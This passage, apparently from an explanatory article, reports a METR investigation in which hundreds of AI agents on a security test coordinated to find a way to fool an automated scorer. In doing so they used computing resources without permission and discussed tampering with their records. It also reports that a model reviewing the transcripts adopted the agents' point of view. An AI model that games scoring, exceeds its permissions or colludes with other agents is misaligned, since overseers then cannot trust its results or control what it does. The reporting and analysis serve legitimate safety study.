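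The information would have been very valuable to the agents. OpenAI's version of the test did not include such a check, so an agent that learned how the scorer worked could have submitted the false proof at once and passed. The answer would have changed the agent's choice, which is what makes information valuable in Good's theorem. The agents also gained control of computing resources they had no permission to use, but mostly used them for the same search. By July 13, when METR's investigation ends, they had found no general way to fool the scorer.

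Persistence explains part of this. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken through the specified weakness, so many agents had tasks they couldn't finish honestly. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and most of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that won't give up on an impossible task will try stranger and stranger things. Agents in *Instrumental Choices* also faced a blocked route, but on a far smaller scale and with far less time.

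Persistence alone doesn't explain what the agents chose to try, though. They identified the one fact they needed to pass and divided up the work of finding it. A persistent agent without this reasoning would have kept attacking the same locked program. The prompts also didn't threaten anyone's survival, and in the transcripts METR examined, the agents discussed tampering with their records to trick the automated scorer, not to hide from people. That fits instrumental reasoning toward passing, a goal that training had rewarded.

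Some of their behaviour fits neither explanation well. Agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do this. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, even though they recognized that it was outside their task. One researcher told METR that the models had learned to collaborate with other agents in some of their training, which might explain this behaviour, but METR did not investigate this.

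METR's account has weaknesses too. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They also couldn't run new tests on the internal model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

The incident is a reason not to conclude too much from good behavior on short tests. GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in its 168 runs of *Instrumental Choices*, which was published in May 2026. Two months later, agents running on its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, joined the attack. They had a harder task, much more time and hundreds of other agents to work with.
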